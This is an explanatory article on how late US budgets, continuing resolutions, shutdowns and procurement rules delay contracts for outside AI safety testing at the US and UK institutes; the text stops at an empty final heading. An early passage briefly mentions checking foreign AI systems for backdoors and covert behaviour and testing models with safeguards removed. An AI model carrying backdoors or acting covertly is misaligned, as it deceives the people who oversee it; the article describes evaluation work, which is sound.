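# How late budgets and reorganizations disrupt government contracts for AI testing

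## How governments pay for outside AI testing

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that examine advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyber-attacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in 2023. Both do much of the testing with their own staff, but they also use companies, universities and non-profit groups to build tests, lend specialists or run experiments. Governments pay these outsiders under budget laws and purchasing rules that long predate language model testing. A late budget or a vacant post can delay an evaluation at several points, some of them months before the evaluator sees a model.

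### The two institutes

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The institute's current name includes "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its main duties as signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and checking foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. The list closely follows the one in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced an earlier name change.

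*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse requests. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies taking part.

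UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models for cyber-attack skills, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of their safeguards and effects on society. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. It used three methods. Automated benchmarks assess a model quickly with hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, a threat expert works through a scenario with the model in depth. Human uplift studies, which resemble randomized trials, measure whether AI helps novices or computer science undergraduates with a potentially harmful task.

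Both institutes have changed names. MeriTalk dates the US institute's first name to 2023, and ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) dates the announcement of its second to 3 June 2025. Its third was in use by 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

| Country | Name | In use |
|---|---|---|
| US | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 2023 to June 2025 |
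| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | by 12 October 2026 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | since February 2025 |

### Why they need outside help

An uplift study in biology needs volunteers, a comparison group without AI, a safe substitute for the dangerous task and specialists who can judge the results. Few government offices have all of these in-house. The method is also unsettled. The US institute did not publish draft guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February. An institute that wants an uplift study therefore cannot order a standard product and has to write much of the design into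 the contract.

Building tests is slow. UK AISI put thousands of staff hours into its first sets of tests, and it expects to keep renewing them as models improve. Developers decide when a model is ready, and an institute that tests before release has to fit its work between that point and the release date. Two or three models may arrive in one month and none in the next, so it can make sense to hire extra people for the busy months. The US institute in particular has little money for spare staff. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

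Some outside help comes without a purchase. UK AISI has offered a bounty for new evaluations and issued an open call for research collaborators. NIST announced that the US institute had signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and the two are working on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff time and equipment but may not pay its partner. A cut in contract money would not end the agreement, but the government's share of the work still depends on salaries that Congress funds.

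### Where the money comes from

In the United States, an appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money for a stated purpose and period. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme or suggests a funding level but supplies no money. News reports often fail to distinguish between the two. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the US institute into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill alone would not give the institute money for contracts, but it would make the institute permanent. At an earlier hearing covered by MeriTalk, Obernolte argued that it is unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

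Most appropriations follow the fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Some money expires on the last day if the agency has not committed it, while other money stays available for longer. This commitment is called an obligation, and an agency usually makes one by signing a contract. The Treasury may pay out the cash much later.

After Congress appropriates money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases it to agencies in portions, by quarter or by project. This step is called apportionment, and an agency may obligate only what OMB has released. An institute can therefore have a full year's appropriation in law and still lack the money for a contract in a given month.

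The British system has fewer of these approval steps. The Treasury sets spending limits for each department, usually several years ahead, and Parliament approves the money annually for a year that starts on 1 April. Before the year begins, Parliament also votes an advance to cover the first months, so departments do not close while they wait for the full vote. British officials still have reason to be careful, because each department's top civil servant answers personally to Parliament for proper spending.

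### The Antideficiency Act

In the US, the Antideficiency Act enforces these distinctions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, lists the law's four prohibitions in *Antideficiency Act*. Federal employees may not commit or spend more than an appropriation contains, commit the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money, or exceed an apportionment. They also may not accept voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property, so an evaluator cannot start work unpaid while waiting for the budget. An older GAO explainer, *Antideficiency Act Background*, compares the appropriation to a bank account that must hold enough to cover the whole cost before an official makes a promise.

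Violations can lead to suspension without pay, dismissal, fines or prison. The agency head must also report each one to the President and to Congress, with a copy to GAO.

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarizes nine such reports, and two of them show how an official can break the law even when there is money in the account. On 26 September 2019, the board of the Export-Import Bank approved a $5 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique. The bank had enough appropriated money, but it had expected to approve the loan in the following fiscal year, and nobody had obtained a large enough apportionment when the board moved the date forward. The bank reported a violation of $4.884 billion. In the other case, which is closer in scale to an AI testing contract, an office of the Department of Agriculture signed a contract for vehicle-tracking software and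 devices on 29 September 2021 without the written approval that the law required from the department's chief information officer. The department held the contracting officer who made the award responsible.

But severe punishment is rare. In seven of the nine reports, the agency found no wilful intent, and the only discipline recorded in the GAO summaries is a verbal counselling. The American Action Forum's *The Antideficiency Act* (2016) reports that nobody had ever been prosecuted under the Act and that agencies had suspended or removed eight employees over the previous ten years.

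Contracting officials are probably cautious because even an honest mistake counts as a violation and can surface years later in a report to Congress. In October 2024, for example, the Department of Labor reported an error it had made in 2017. Fear of prison probably explains little of the caution. Officials face nothing comparable for signing a week late, so they seem likely to wait for certainty even where the law would let the work go ahead. The Act does not stop staff working under a current budget from planning an evaluation, drafting its terms or talking to possible bidders.

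### The life of one contract

Suppose the US institute learns in January that a developer will hand over a new model in June. The institute wants a small group of virologists to write a test and grade the model's answers, and it expects a non-profit evaluator to charge about $200,000 for this work.

To buy outside testing, technical staff first describe the work, the expertise they need and the delivery date. Someone with authority over the budget then has to choose the project over others. That person may hold the request back if the institute does not yet know its budget for the year. The position may also be vacant. Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July 2026 after three months in office, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An acting head can approve a purchase, so such a vacancy does not legally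 block one, but it leaves the decision to someone who also has to run the rest of NIST.

**Funds certification.** The request now goes to a finance official, who confirms that the $200,000 exists and that the institute may use it for this purpose. Under the Commerce Department's purchasing rules, in *Subpart 1332.7*, only designated certifying officers may do this. The contracting officer, who has the power to sign for the government, must have a request form with the certifier's name, the certified sum, the technical specifications and the administrative approvals. Without an appropriation and an apportionment, the certifying officer has no funds to certify. Even with both, the request can stall because the certifying officer is away or nobody is in place to give one of the approvals.

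An agency that lacks funds can still sign a contract, but only a conditional one. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rulebook, a contracting officer must either obtain written assurance that adequate funds are available before signing or make the contract expressly conditional on them (CustomsMobile, *Federal Acquisition Regulations System*). A conditional contract lets the paperwork proceed, but the government owes the evaluator nothing until the money arrives and the contracting officer gives notice. Officials are now rewriting the FAR, and the new text that agencies already use, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps a section on contracts conditional on funds. The formal rule-making has not yet reached contract funding, which is not covered by the June 2026 proposed rules described in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

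In the solicitation stage, the contracting officer publishes the terms and invites offers. Evaluators write proposals at their own expense, and technical staff compare them. The office can issue the invitation before the money arrives if it states that any award depends on funding, but it may prefer to wait because a cancelled competition wastes everyone's effort. This stage also requires a contracting officer with time to run it and at least one reviewer who knows enough virology to judge whether a well-written proposal is also sound.

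**Award and obligation.** When the contracting officer signs, the $200,000 becomes an obligation. Before then, the institute can drop the project and owe the bidders nothing. Afterwards it can still end the contract, but it will normally have to pay for work done and for reasonable costs of stopping. The officer cannot sign if the money is not available. A stopgap budget also bars new activities, which may or may not include a particular contract. If the money expires, the institute loses it unless the contract is signed by 30 September. Officials cannot avoid that deadline by having another agency hold the money. The Defense Acquisition University moved funds to another agency for repairs the university had not yet specified, and that agency committed them to new projects after they had expired. The same GAO compilation lists this as a $4.9 million violation.

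**Work and payment.** The virologists write the test and the evaluator delivers it. The invoice becomes payable only after an official at the institute checks and accepts the test. The obligated money remains available to pay the invoice even if the next year's budget is late, so the main risk at this stage is that no official is available to provide access to the model, accept the work or process the invoice.

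The evaluator has to pay salaries while it waits for the government's payment. A purchase of this size would normally go through simplified procedures, for which *FAR Overhaul* rules out payment before the government accepts the work, unless the agency's own regulations permit it. Agencies aim to pay small businesses within 15 days of a proper invoice, but a non-profit evaluator does not count as a small business under federal rules, even if it has little money. It can ask to deliver the work in parts, so that the government accepts and pays for each part separately.

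Trouble at any of these points can lead to delay, cancellation or deterrence. Delay means the work happens later than planned. For example, a test might take place in September, after the developer has already released the model. Cancellation means the institute drops work it had planned or agreed to buy. Deterrence means a capable evaluator sees the terms and doesn't bid, so the contract file has no record of the loss.

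## What a continuing resolution forbids

When a fiscal year starts without full appropriations, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, mostly at last year's rate. NIST has worked under one since 1 October 2026. The President signed it on 2 September, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. For each agency it covers, it runs until 11 December or until Congress passes that agency's full-year act, whichever comes first.

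A continuing resolution can delay a testing contract either by barring the work, because the agency had no money or authority for it in the previous fiscal year, or by allowing the work but releasing too little money to award the contract. The remedies differ, so the contracting officer needs to know which problem applies.

### The clauses

*Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a plain-language summary by Senate Appropriations Committee staff, gives the bill's wording as it stood on 2 August, six days before the Senate vote. It describes sections 101 to 115 as standard provisions, so the next continuing resolution will probably repeat most of them.

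Section 101 provides money to continue projects and activities at the rate and under the conditions set in the fiscal year 2026 appropriations acts, including the one that funds NIST. It contains no dollar figures, so each agency calculates its rate from those acts.

Section 104 bars agencies across the government from using CR money "to initiate or resume any project or activity" that had no appropriations, funds or other authority in fiscal year 2026. The word "resume" means the bar also covers a programme that had money in 2025 but none in 2026.

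Section 102 sets stricter rules for the Department of Defense. The department may not start producing an item that it has never funded for production, or produce existing items faster. It also may not begin, resume or continue a project that had no funding in 2026. Section 102 defines "project" down to single lines in the defence budget, while section 104 leaves "project or activity" undefined. A defence contractor's experience of CRs is therefore a poor guide to what NIST may do.

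Under a CR, section 109 stops some programmes from handing out most or all of their money in the first weeks of the fiscal year, as they normally would. The clause mentions distributions to states, foreign countries, "grantees, or others", and the staff summary describes it as a limit on grants. It would matter more to an institute that wanted to award a large round of university grants in October than to one that wanted to sign a testing contract.

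Under section 110, agencies may take "only the most limited funding action" that the law permits to keep existing work going. The clause gives no figure or test. OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025) adds that each agency should operate at a minimal level until it receives its regular appropriation. Officials have to judge what that means for a particular purchase, and they can defend a three-month extension more easily than a three-year award.

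Congress writes these limits to preserve its choices for full-year funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) explains. Whatever an agency spends under a CR counts against the amount it finally receives. For NIST, that amount could be much lower than last year's. Its main research account had $1,249.2 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the President requested $729.2 million and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1,000 million, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*. If NIST spent at the 2026 rate until 31 March and Congress then settled on the House figure, NIST would have to cut its daily spending by about 40% for the rest of the year. A manager who spends less than the CR allows may be preparing for such a cut. An evaluator whose contract is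 late cannot easily tell whether the law or a manager's caution caused the delay.

### What counts as a new start

A CR bars new starts, which are projects or activities that had no funding or authority in the previous year. Section 104 does not mention contracts, suppliers or offices, so a new contract is not automatically a new start. According to OMB, an activity is also not a new start if the agency had authority to carry it out in the previous year but did not do so.

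OMB reads "project or activity" more broadly in one clause of a continuing resolution than in another. In the clause that sets the funding rate, the phrase usually means the whole appropriation account. In the clause that forbids new starts, it means a specific activity, such as one programme within the account.

NIST's research account pays for a wide range of science, and AI testing is a small part of it. If the relevant activity is "measuring AI systems", almost any model evaluation continues work that NIST funded last year. If the activity is "testing AI for biological risks", an evaluation of how well a model manipulates voters could count as new. On the narrowest reading, each study would be its own activity, and NIST could commission almost no research until Congress passed a full budget. That seems too strict, particularly because Congress divided projects finely for the Department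 of Defense and did not repeat that division in section 104. But this is an inference from the drafting, and a cautious agency lawyer might still want to see the work described in last year's budget papers.

### Five purchases

Section 104 is clear about option years, repeat purchases and changes of name, and it clearly bars a programme that had neither money nor authority in 2026. It is less clear about an existing programme that grows, or about work named in a new bill that NIST could already have funded.

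An option lets the government extend a contract on terms both sides have already agreed to. Suppose the institute signed a one-year testing contract in 2026 with an option for a second year. Using the option continues work that was funded in 2026, so it is not a new start. The contracting officer still needs enough money to cover what the option commits the government to pay.

**A new contract for the same testing.** The old contract may have had no option, or the institute may want to replace an evaluator that did poor work. Section 104 does not bar a new contract in these cases because the activity is not new. Section 110 may still affect the terms. If the current evaluator could continue for two months, officials may decide that a large new award goes beyond the most limited action. They could then sign for a shorter period or a smaller first task.

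**A programme first funded in the pending bill.** Committees in both chambers have drafted 2027 bills for the Commerce Department, but a draft bill gives NIST no money or authority. The Senate committee's bill would provide $81.06 billion across all the agencies it covers, according to the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If the final version funds a laboratory to test AI-controlled robots, and NIST had no money or authority for one in fiscal year 2026, NIST would have to wait for the bill to become law. Passing Representative Obernolte's authorization bill in the meantime would not help, because only authority that existed during fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, counts under section 104.

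The answer could be different if NIST had been free to pay for robot testing from its general research money in 2026. NIST could then argue that funds were available last year and that the new bill only gives the work its own budget line. OMB's guidance on authorized but unexecuted work supports this argument, though it does not settle how specific the earlier authority had to be.

Section 104 does not ban growth in an existing programme, whereas the defence clause forbids higher production rates. A study with 200 volunteers instead of 50 is still the same activity, and NIST may run it if the money fits within last year's rate. If a programme changes in kind as well as size, such as a cyber-attack programme that expands to cover chemical weapons, officials have to decide whether the added work is part of the old activity or a new one. Only the broad reading of "project or activity" would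 allow the chemical work.

Renaming the US institute from CAISI to CAISSI does not by itself make its testing a new start, because section 104 applies to the work. The defence clause also covers any "organization" that had no funding the year before, so a renamed defence office might have to show that it is the same body as before. If the institute gained new duties with its new name, officials would have to check each duty separately.

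All five answers concern money that the CR provides. Section 104 does not restrict unexpired money from an earlier appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* notes that OMB has to release such money again at the start of each fiscal year. NIST could use any it has left to begin a new test programme during a CR, provided the earlier appropriation covered that purpose.

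### How much money the institute can use

Even for lawful work, an agency under a CR receives only part of its annual rate. OMB multiplies that rate by the share of the year that the CR covers and usually releases the result automatically through a bulletin. OMB's *Apportionment of the Continuing Resolution(s) for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), for example, released each account's share on 1 October 2024 for a CR that ran to 20 December. The agency receives the share for the whole period at once, although OMB calculates it by the day.

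Suppose NIST applies the same formula to the US institute's $10 million a year. The current CR covers the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, so the institute would have $10 million × 72/365, or about $1.97 million. If Congress extended the CR to 31 March, it would cover 182 days and the institute would have about $4.99 million in total.

Now suppose the institute wants to sign a $3 million contract for a year of testing. Because it funded the same kind of testing in 2026, the contract is not a new start. But if the contracting officer has to commit the full price at signing, the institute's $1.97 million is not enough, and it has to wait for the next CR or a full-year appropriation.

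Even a CR to 31 March might not release enough money for the contract, because the institute also has to pay for staff, computing and other purchases. If those costs use the remaining $7 million of its annual budget and are spread evenly through the year, only about $1.5 million would be left for the contract by the end of March.

| | CR to 11 December | CR to 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Days covered | 72 | 182 |
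| Institute's share of $10 million | $1.97 million | $4.99 million |
| Other costs, at $7 million a year | $1.38 million | $3.49 million |
| Left for the testing contract | $0.59 million | $1.50 million |

Section 112 of the CR lets an agency draw salary money faster if it would otherwise have to put staff on unpaid leave. The agency must first cut or defer administrative costs other than staff. A testing contract may or may not count as an administrative cost, but a manager short of money would have a reason to postpone it.

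These figures assume that NIST holds the institute to its daily share. But OMB applies the formula to whole accounts, and a $3 million contract is little more than 1% of the roughly $246 million that NIST's research account receives for 72 days. Unless OMB or NIST has set a separate limit for the institute, NIST could give it more than its daily share in the autumn and let other programmes catch up later. NIST can also ask OMB for an exception apportionment, which releases more than the automatic amount. Either way, somebody senior has to decide to put the AI contract ahead of another programme's needs when the whole account may be about to shrink.

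### Paying in instalments

The institute can also reduce the amount it needs at signing by using an incrementally funded contract, in which the government commits part of the price at the start and adds the rest through later amendments. The contract must limit what the government owes to the amount committed so far. Without that limit, the officer would be promising the full $3 million on the first day, which the Antideficiency Act forbids if the money is not available.

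In the example, the institute could commit $590,000 in October and raise the total to about $1.5 million when an extension to 31 March took effect. It would add the remaining half after Congress passed the full-year act. The evaluator could begin in October instead of waiting until spring.

Instalments suit work that the institute can use piece by piece, such as monthly red-teaming sessions. They are less suitable for a single large study, because half an uplift trial may yield no usable result. Under budget law, an agency is also generally expected to fund an indivisible task in full at the start. The institute could instead divide the project into a study design, a pilot and a main trial, and make the later phases contract options. If the money ran out after the pilot, the institute would still have a design and some early data.

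This arrangement moves part of the risk to the evaluator, which may have to recruit specialists for a $3 million project with only $590,000 committed. Each instalment also needs its own funds certification and signature, so a vacancy in the finance office could interrupt work already under way. Instalments cannot be used to fund a new start, because section 104 bars even the first payment.

### Anomalies and the November 2026 request

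Congress can make exceptions to all of these rules by writing an "anomaly" into a CR, which gives a named programme more money or authority than the general rule allows. According to OMB, some anomalies raise a programme's annual rate, while "spend-faster" anomalies keep the annual rate but let the agency use more of it early. A spend-faster anomaly would solve the problem of the $3 million contract. A new test programme would need an anomaly that lifted the section 104 bar.

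Section 130 of the current CR lifts the ban on new starts for several nuclear weapons projects, partly to prevent the termination of a contract for an electrical upgrade at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Officials must notify Congress within three days each time they use the exception. Within the Commerce Department, Congress made exceptions for the census, weather satellites and a broadband programme, but none for NIST.

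Requests for anomalies usually begin inside the agencies. Under its own guidance, OMB had to ask agencies by 11 November what they would need after the current CR expired, and it may give them as little as 24 hours to reply. To get a request onto the list, the US institute would have needed someone who knew which contracts were due in the winter and could persuade NIST, the Commerce Department and OMB to support them. The institute had only an acting director at the time.

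The White House sent Congress its list of requested exceptions on 23 November. The 12-page document covers 22 Pentagon programmes, including the Golden Dome missile defence system, for which the White House wants $5 billion. It also wants more than $2 billion for fighting wildfires and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases (Rosenberg, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, 2026). The administration requested a further $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, arguing that work would otherwise miss its deadline (Smith, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, 2026). It also wants to keep the exceptions in the current CR (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026).

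Neither these accounts nor CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions a request for NIST or the US institute. They focus on the largest and most disputed items, including multibillion-dollar programmes, so they could have left out a small request, such as one for an institute with a budget of $10 million.

The next CR may last much longer than the current one. CBS News and Akin report 31 March as a possible end date, but Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers February. If Congress chose March and made no exception for the institute, a test programme that counted as a new start would have to wait until at least April, unless NIST had money from earlier years to pay for it or Congress passed the full-year act early.

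## What shutdowns and late budgets do to contracts

If the current CR expires on 11 December 2026 without another CR or a full-year act in place, NIST will enter a lapse, commonly called a shutdown. While a CR limits what an agency may buy, a lapse stops almost all buying and also sends home many of the people who manage the agency's existing contracts.

At the start of December, a funding lapse that month looked avoidable. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. But by 2 December negotiators were close to agreeing on a continuing resolution (CR) into late March, and both parties expected to settle their main dispute, over military action against Iran, before the 11 December deadline (The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military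 action*).

### Commerce's funding since October 2023

NIST gets its annual funding through the Commerce Department's appropriations, which Congress has not passed on time in any year since the US institute was founded.

| Fiscal year | Dates | What funded the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 October to 17 November 2023 | First CR |
| 2024 | 18 November 2023 to 2 February 2024 | Second CR |
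| 2024 | 3 February to 8 March 2024 | Third CR |
| 2024 | 9 March to 30 September 2024 | Full-year act, signed 9 March |
| 2025 | 1 October to 20 December 2024 | First CR |
| 2025 | 21 December 2024 to 14 March 2025 | Second CR |
| 2025 | 15 March to 30 September 2025 | Full-year CR (Public Law 119-4), signed 15 March |
| 2026 | 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Nothing: a lapse of 43 days |
| 2026 | 13 November 2025 to 22 January 2026 | CR (Public Law 119-37), due to end on 30 January |
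| 2026 | 23 January to 30 September 2026 | Full-year act (Public Law 119-74), signed 23 January |
| 2027 | 1 October to 11 December 2026 | CR |

A lapse this month would be the third of the year by the count in Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), but neither of the first two interrupted funding for NIST. The first lasted from 31 January to 3 February, and Commerce already had its full-year money because the President had signed the department's bill eight days before the lapse began. The second ran from 14 February to 30 April and affected parts of the Department of Homeland Security, as The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reports. The autumn 2025 shutdown is therefore the only one that has interrupted funding for the US institute, which was then called CAISI.

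### Who stops work

The full-year CR for 2025 expired at 11:59 pm on 30 September, and the White House's *Status of Agency Operations* (2025) told agencies to carry out their shutdown plans. According to Friedman's *Shutdown plans* (2025), Commerce's plan cut the number of NIST employees at work from 3,426 to 1,183. The 1,183 figure does not show how many of CAISI's testers or NIST's contracting officers stayed. It may also overstate how much ordinary research could continue, since NIST had separate CHIPS and Science Act money for semiconductor work.

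Under the plan, most NIST research would stop, but CAISI could continue "certain activities" that were "funded through means other than annual appropriations," as quoted in Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025). This wording allowed some testing to continue but did not guarantee any.

The 2023 edition of the Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* dates from just before the AI institute existed, but it sets out the rules behind that sentence. Work can continue if it has money from outside the current year's appropriation, or if it is "excepted", for example because it protects life or property. NIST expected to keep running programmes that other agencies or outside customers paid for, along with "certain programs protecting national security". A CAISI evaluation funded by another agency might have qualified. One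 funded from NIST's own annual budget would have been harder to justify. The emergency exception requires a reasonable likelihood that delay would significantly endanger people or property, and a routine test of an AI model would rarely meet that standard, even one concerning biological weapons.

OMB (2025) made substitute money harder to find by telling agencies that their plans should not "repurpose" balances or assume transfers between accounts, although they could ask for exceptions. Without an exception, CAISI could not plan to pay for its testing with money left over in another NIST programme.

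The 2023 plan is vaguer about contracting officers. It assigned about 24 employees in NIST's management office to send furlough and contract notices, which would take up to a day. After that, the office would provide only the contract support that excepted work needed. The plan doesn't say how many contracting officers there would be, so it doesn't show whether CAISI had one available in October 2025. If not, an evaluation that was allowed to continue could still have been held up by a question that only a contracting officer may answer.

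NIST also laid off staff during the shutdown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports fewer than 40 layoffs by mid-October but doesn't identify the offices affected. The law that ended the shutdown cancelled layoffs that agencies had begun during it.

### A contract that already has its money

An evaluator can often keep working if the contracting officer committed the full price before funding lapsed. After a three-day lapse in January 2018, NIST told contractors in *Contract Performance Following the End to the Lapse in Appropriations* (2018) that funded contracts had generally continued if they did not need government buildings or equipment, or active supervision by federal staff.

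A longer lapse is harder to work through. On 1 October 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) sent instructions to contractors working for eight of its offices and bureaus. NIST was not among them, so its contractors may have received different terms, but the notice shows how another part of the same department handled the problem:

1. A contractor whose work supports excepted operations receives a notice to continue, in full or in part. Everyone else must assume that their contract is not excepted.
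2. If the contracting officer issues a stop-work order, the contractor stops as instructed.
3. Without such an order, the contractor can continue until it needs further technical direction from the government. Then it must stop.
4. A service contractor can expect to work for up to two weeks on directions it received before the lapse. After that, the department may need to issue a stop-work order.

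Under these terms, the virologists from the earlier example could keep writing test questions at their own universities, but they would have to wait for any decision from the institute on whether a question revealed too much about a dangerous method. A team that tests models on government computers would probably stop on the first day, because the 2023 plan reserves the department's buildings and systems for people who support excepted work. Evaluators who got access directly from the developer could keep testing for longer.

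The evaluator may also be paid late. Under the 2023 plan, finance staff could still pay bills for work ordered before the lapse, but only after someone had accepted the work. According to the plan, the department might have to recall employees to approve invoices during a long lapse. An evaluator that delivers a finished test in the first week of October could therefore wait more than a month for payment, even with a valid contract.

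The rules are less strict for cooperative agreements, which agencies use to support a partner's work while taking part in it themselves. Under guidance from the Department of Commerce (2025), partners with existing awards can keep working and draw their money through an automatic payment system, although those who spend first and claim the money back may have to wait. That would help a university with a multi-year research programme, but an agency that mainly wants to buy a service for itself has to use a contract instead.

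A change of payment system can also delay payments. NIST stopped accepting invoices on 12 September 2026 while it moved to a new system, which it expected to open on 21 October, according to Starbridge's *Notice to NIST Contractors of Transition to IPP RFP* (2026). That gap is nearly as long as the 2025 shutdown. It began while NIST had a full-year appropriation and continued under a CR, so Congress may not have been responsible if a contractor went unpaid this autumn.

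### A contract waiting for its next instalment

Each instalment of funding is a new obligation, even under a signed contract. In a furlough letter dated 30 October 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) said that it could make no further obligations except for an orderly shutdown or excepted activities. An evaluator can use up the money already committed, but the contracting officer normally cannot add more from a lapsed appropriation.

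Instalments sized to fit a CR tend to run out just when a shutdown might start. Take the $3 million, one-year contract from the previous section, with $590,000 committed on 1 October 2026. If the evaluator spends at an even rate, that money will run out on about 11 December, the day the CR ends. If a shutdown follows, the evaluator has to send its specialists home or pay them itself, with no promise that the government will reimburse it.

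A shutdown can also cause the government to lose an option to extend a contract. The government usually has to use an option by a set date. If that date falls during a shutdown and nobody can sign, the evaluator no longer has to provide a second year at the agreed price. It may still be willing to, but that would require a new agreement and possibly a new competition.

Work does not resume automatically when the government reopens. After a lapse, NIST notified contractors that anyone with an option due or a contract that needed funding would have to contact the contracting officer. By then, a contractor that tests AI may have lost a biologist to another project.

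### A contract that nobody has signed

A contract awaiting award is the most vulnerable, because the government owes the bidder nothing. During a funding lapse, the contracting officer cannot commit current-year money to it, and any review of proposals stops unless the project is excepted. AIP reports that science agencies similarly halted grant reviews and new awards in autumn 2025, while many let researchers spend money they had already received.

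Delays can continue after a shutdown ends. Bidders may have to confirm that their prices are still valid and that the experts they named are still available. Returning officials also face a backlog. Under the 2023 plan, each part of the department must decide which contracts come first, consider claims for extra costs and prepare invoices for payment. A contract for a small AI test would have to compete for officials' attention with building repairs, laboratory equipment and everything else NIST buys.

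Suppose CAISI had a $3 million contract ready to sign on 1 October 2025, but needed its full-year budget to cover the price. It would have waited 43 days for the shutdown to end and another 71 days under a continuing resolution, until 23 January. The shutdown would account for less than two-fifths of the wait. CAISI might have been able to afford a $200,000 contract for continuing work as soon as the government reopened, in which case almost all of the delay would have come from the shutdown and the backlog.

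### The shorter buying season

Even in a year without a shutdown, a late budget leaves less time to run competitions and sign contracts. Commerce waited 160 days for its full-year funding in fiscal year 2024, 165 days in 2025 and 114 days in 2026. If Congress extends the current continuing resolution to 31 March and passes the full-year act when that resolution expires, the wait will be 182 days, or half the year.

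The testing office has to wait for its money even after the President signs an appropriation. OMB has up to 30 days to apportion the funds, and NIST then has to divide its share among its programmes. The total may also have changed from the previous year. NIST (2026) shows $843.9 million for its laboratory programmes in fiscal year 2026, down from $857.2 million the year before. The cut was only 1.6%, but managers learned the final figure almost four months into the year and had to find the savings in the remaining months.

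How much time the institute loses depends partly on what it does while it waits. Suppose a purchase takes four months from the published invitation to the signature, Congress acts in mid-March, and the testing office learns its budget in mid-April. If the office starts the competition only then, it will sign in mid-August. If it publishes the invitation in December, with a warning that any award depends on funding, it can finish the competition under the CR and sign in April. Congress causes the delay until April, and the other four months come from the office's decision to wait or from a lack of staff to prepare the purchase earlier.

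Starting early risks outdated specifications as well as a cancelled competition. A test designed in December for one model may need changes by April if the developer has added new tools or released a successor.

After a late budget, purchases from across the agency also arrive together. Contracting officers who had few large awards to sign in the winter may face several at once in the spring and summer. To save time, an office may extend an existing contract instead of inviting new bids. It may also give bidders less time to submit proposals, which favours firms that employ professional government proposal writers.

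### Money without a September deadline

Congress appropriates NIST's main research account "to remain available until expended", so the 30 September deadline does not apply to it. The US institute can carry that money into October and sign a contract when the work is ready, and it has no legal reason to rush a poor study through in the last week of September.

This does not make the money available sooner. If Congress passes the budget in March, the institute must rely until then on what the CR releases and whatever it has left from earlier years. Leftover money is particularly useful when the new budget is late, because the CR's ban on new starts does not apply to it. It also remains legally available during a lapse, provided that OMB has released it and the right officials are at work. An institute that ended September with $1 million uncommitted could use it to keep a testing contract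 going through a shutdown.

A large reserve is hard to defend, however, because Congress or OMB may take unspent money as a sign that an office does not need its full budget the next year. For an institute with $10 million a year, even a $1 million reserve leaves a tenth of the budget unspent.

Some of the money for AI testing may still expire, because when another agency pays NIST to carry out an evaluation, its money usually keeps the original expiry date. NIST's contracting officers may also handle purchases with expiring money first in August and September. If so, the institute's own contracts could be delayed longer because they can legally be signed later.

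### What studies of late budgets have found

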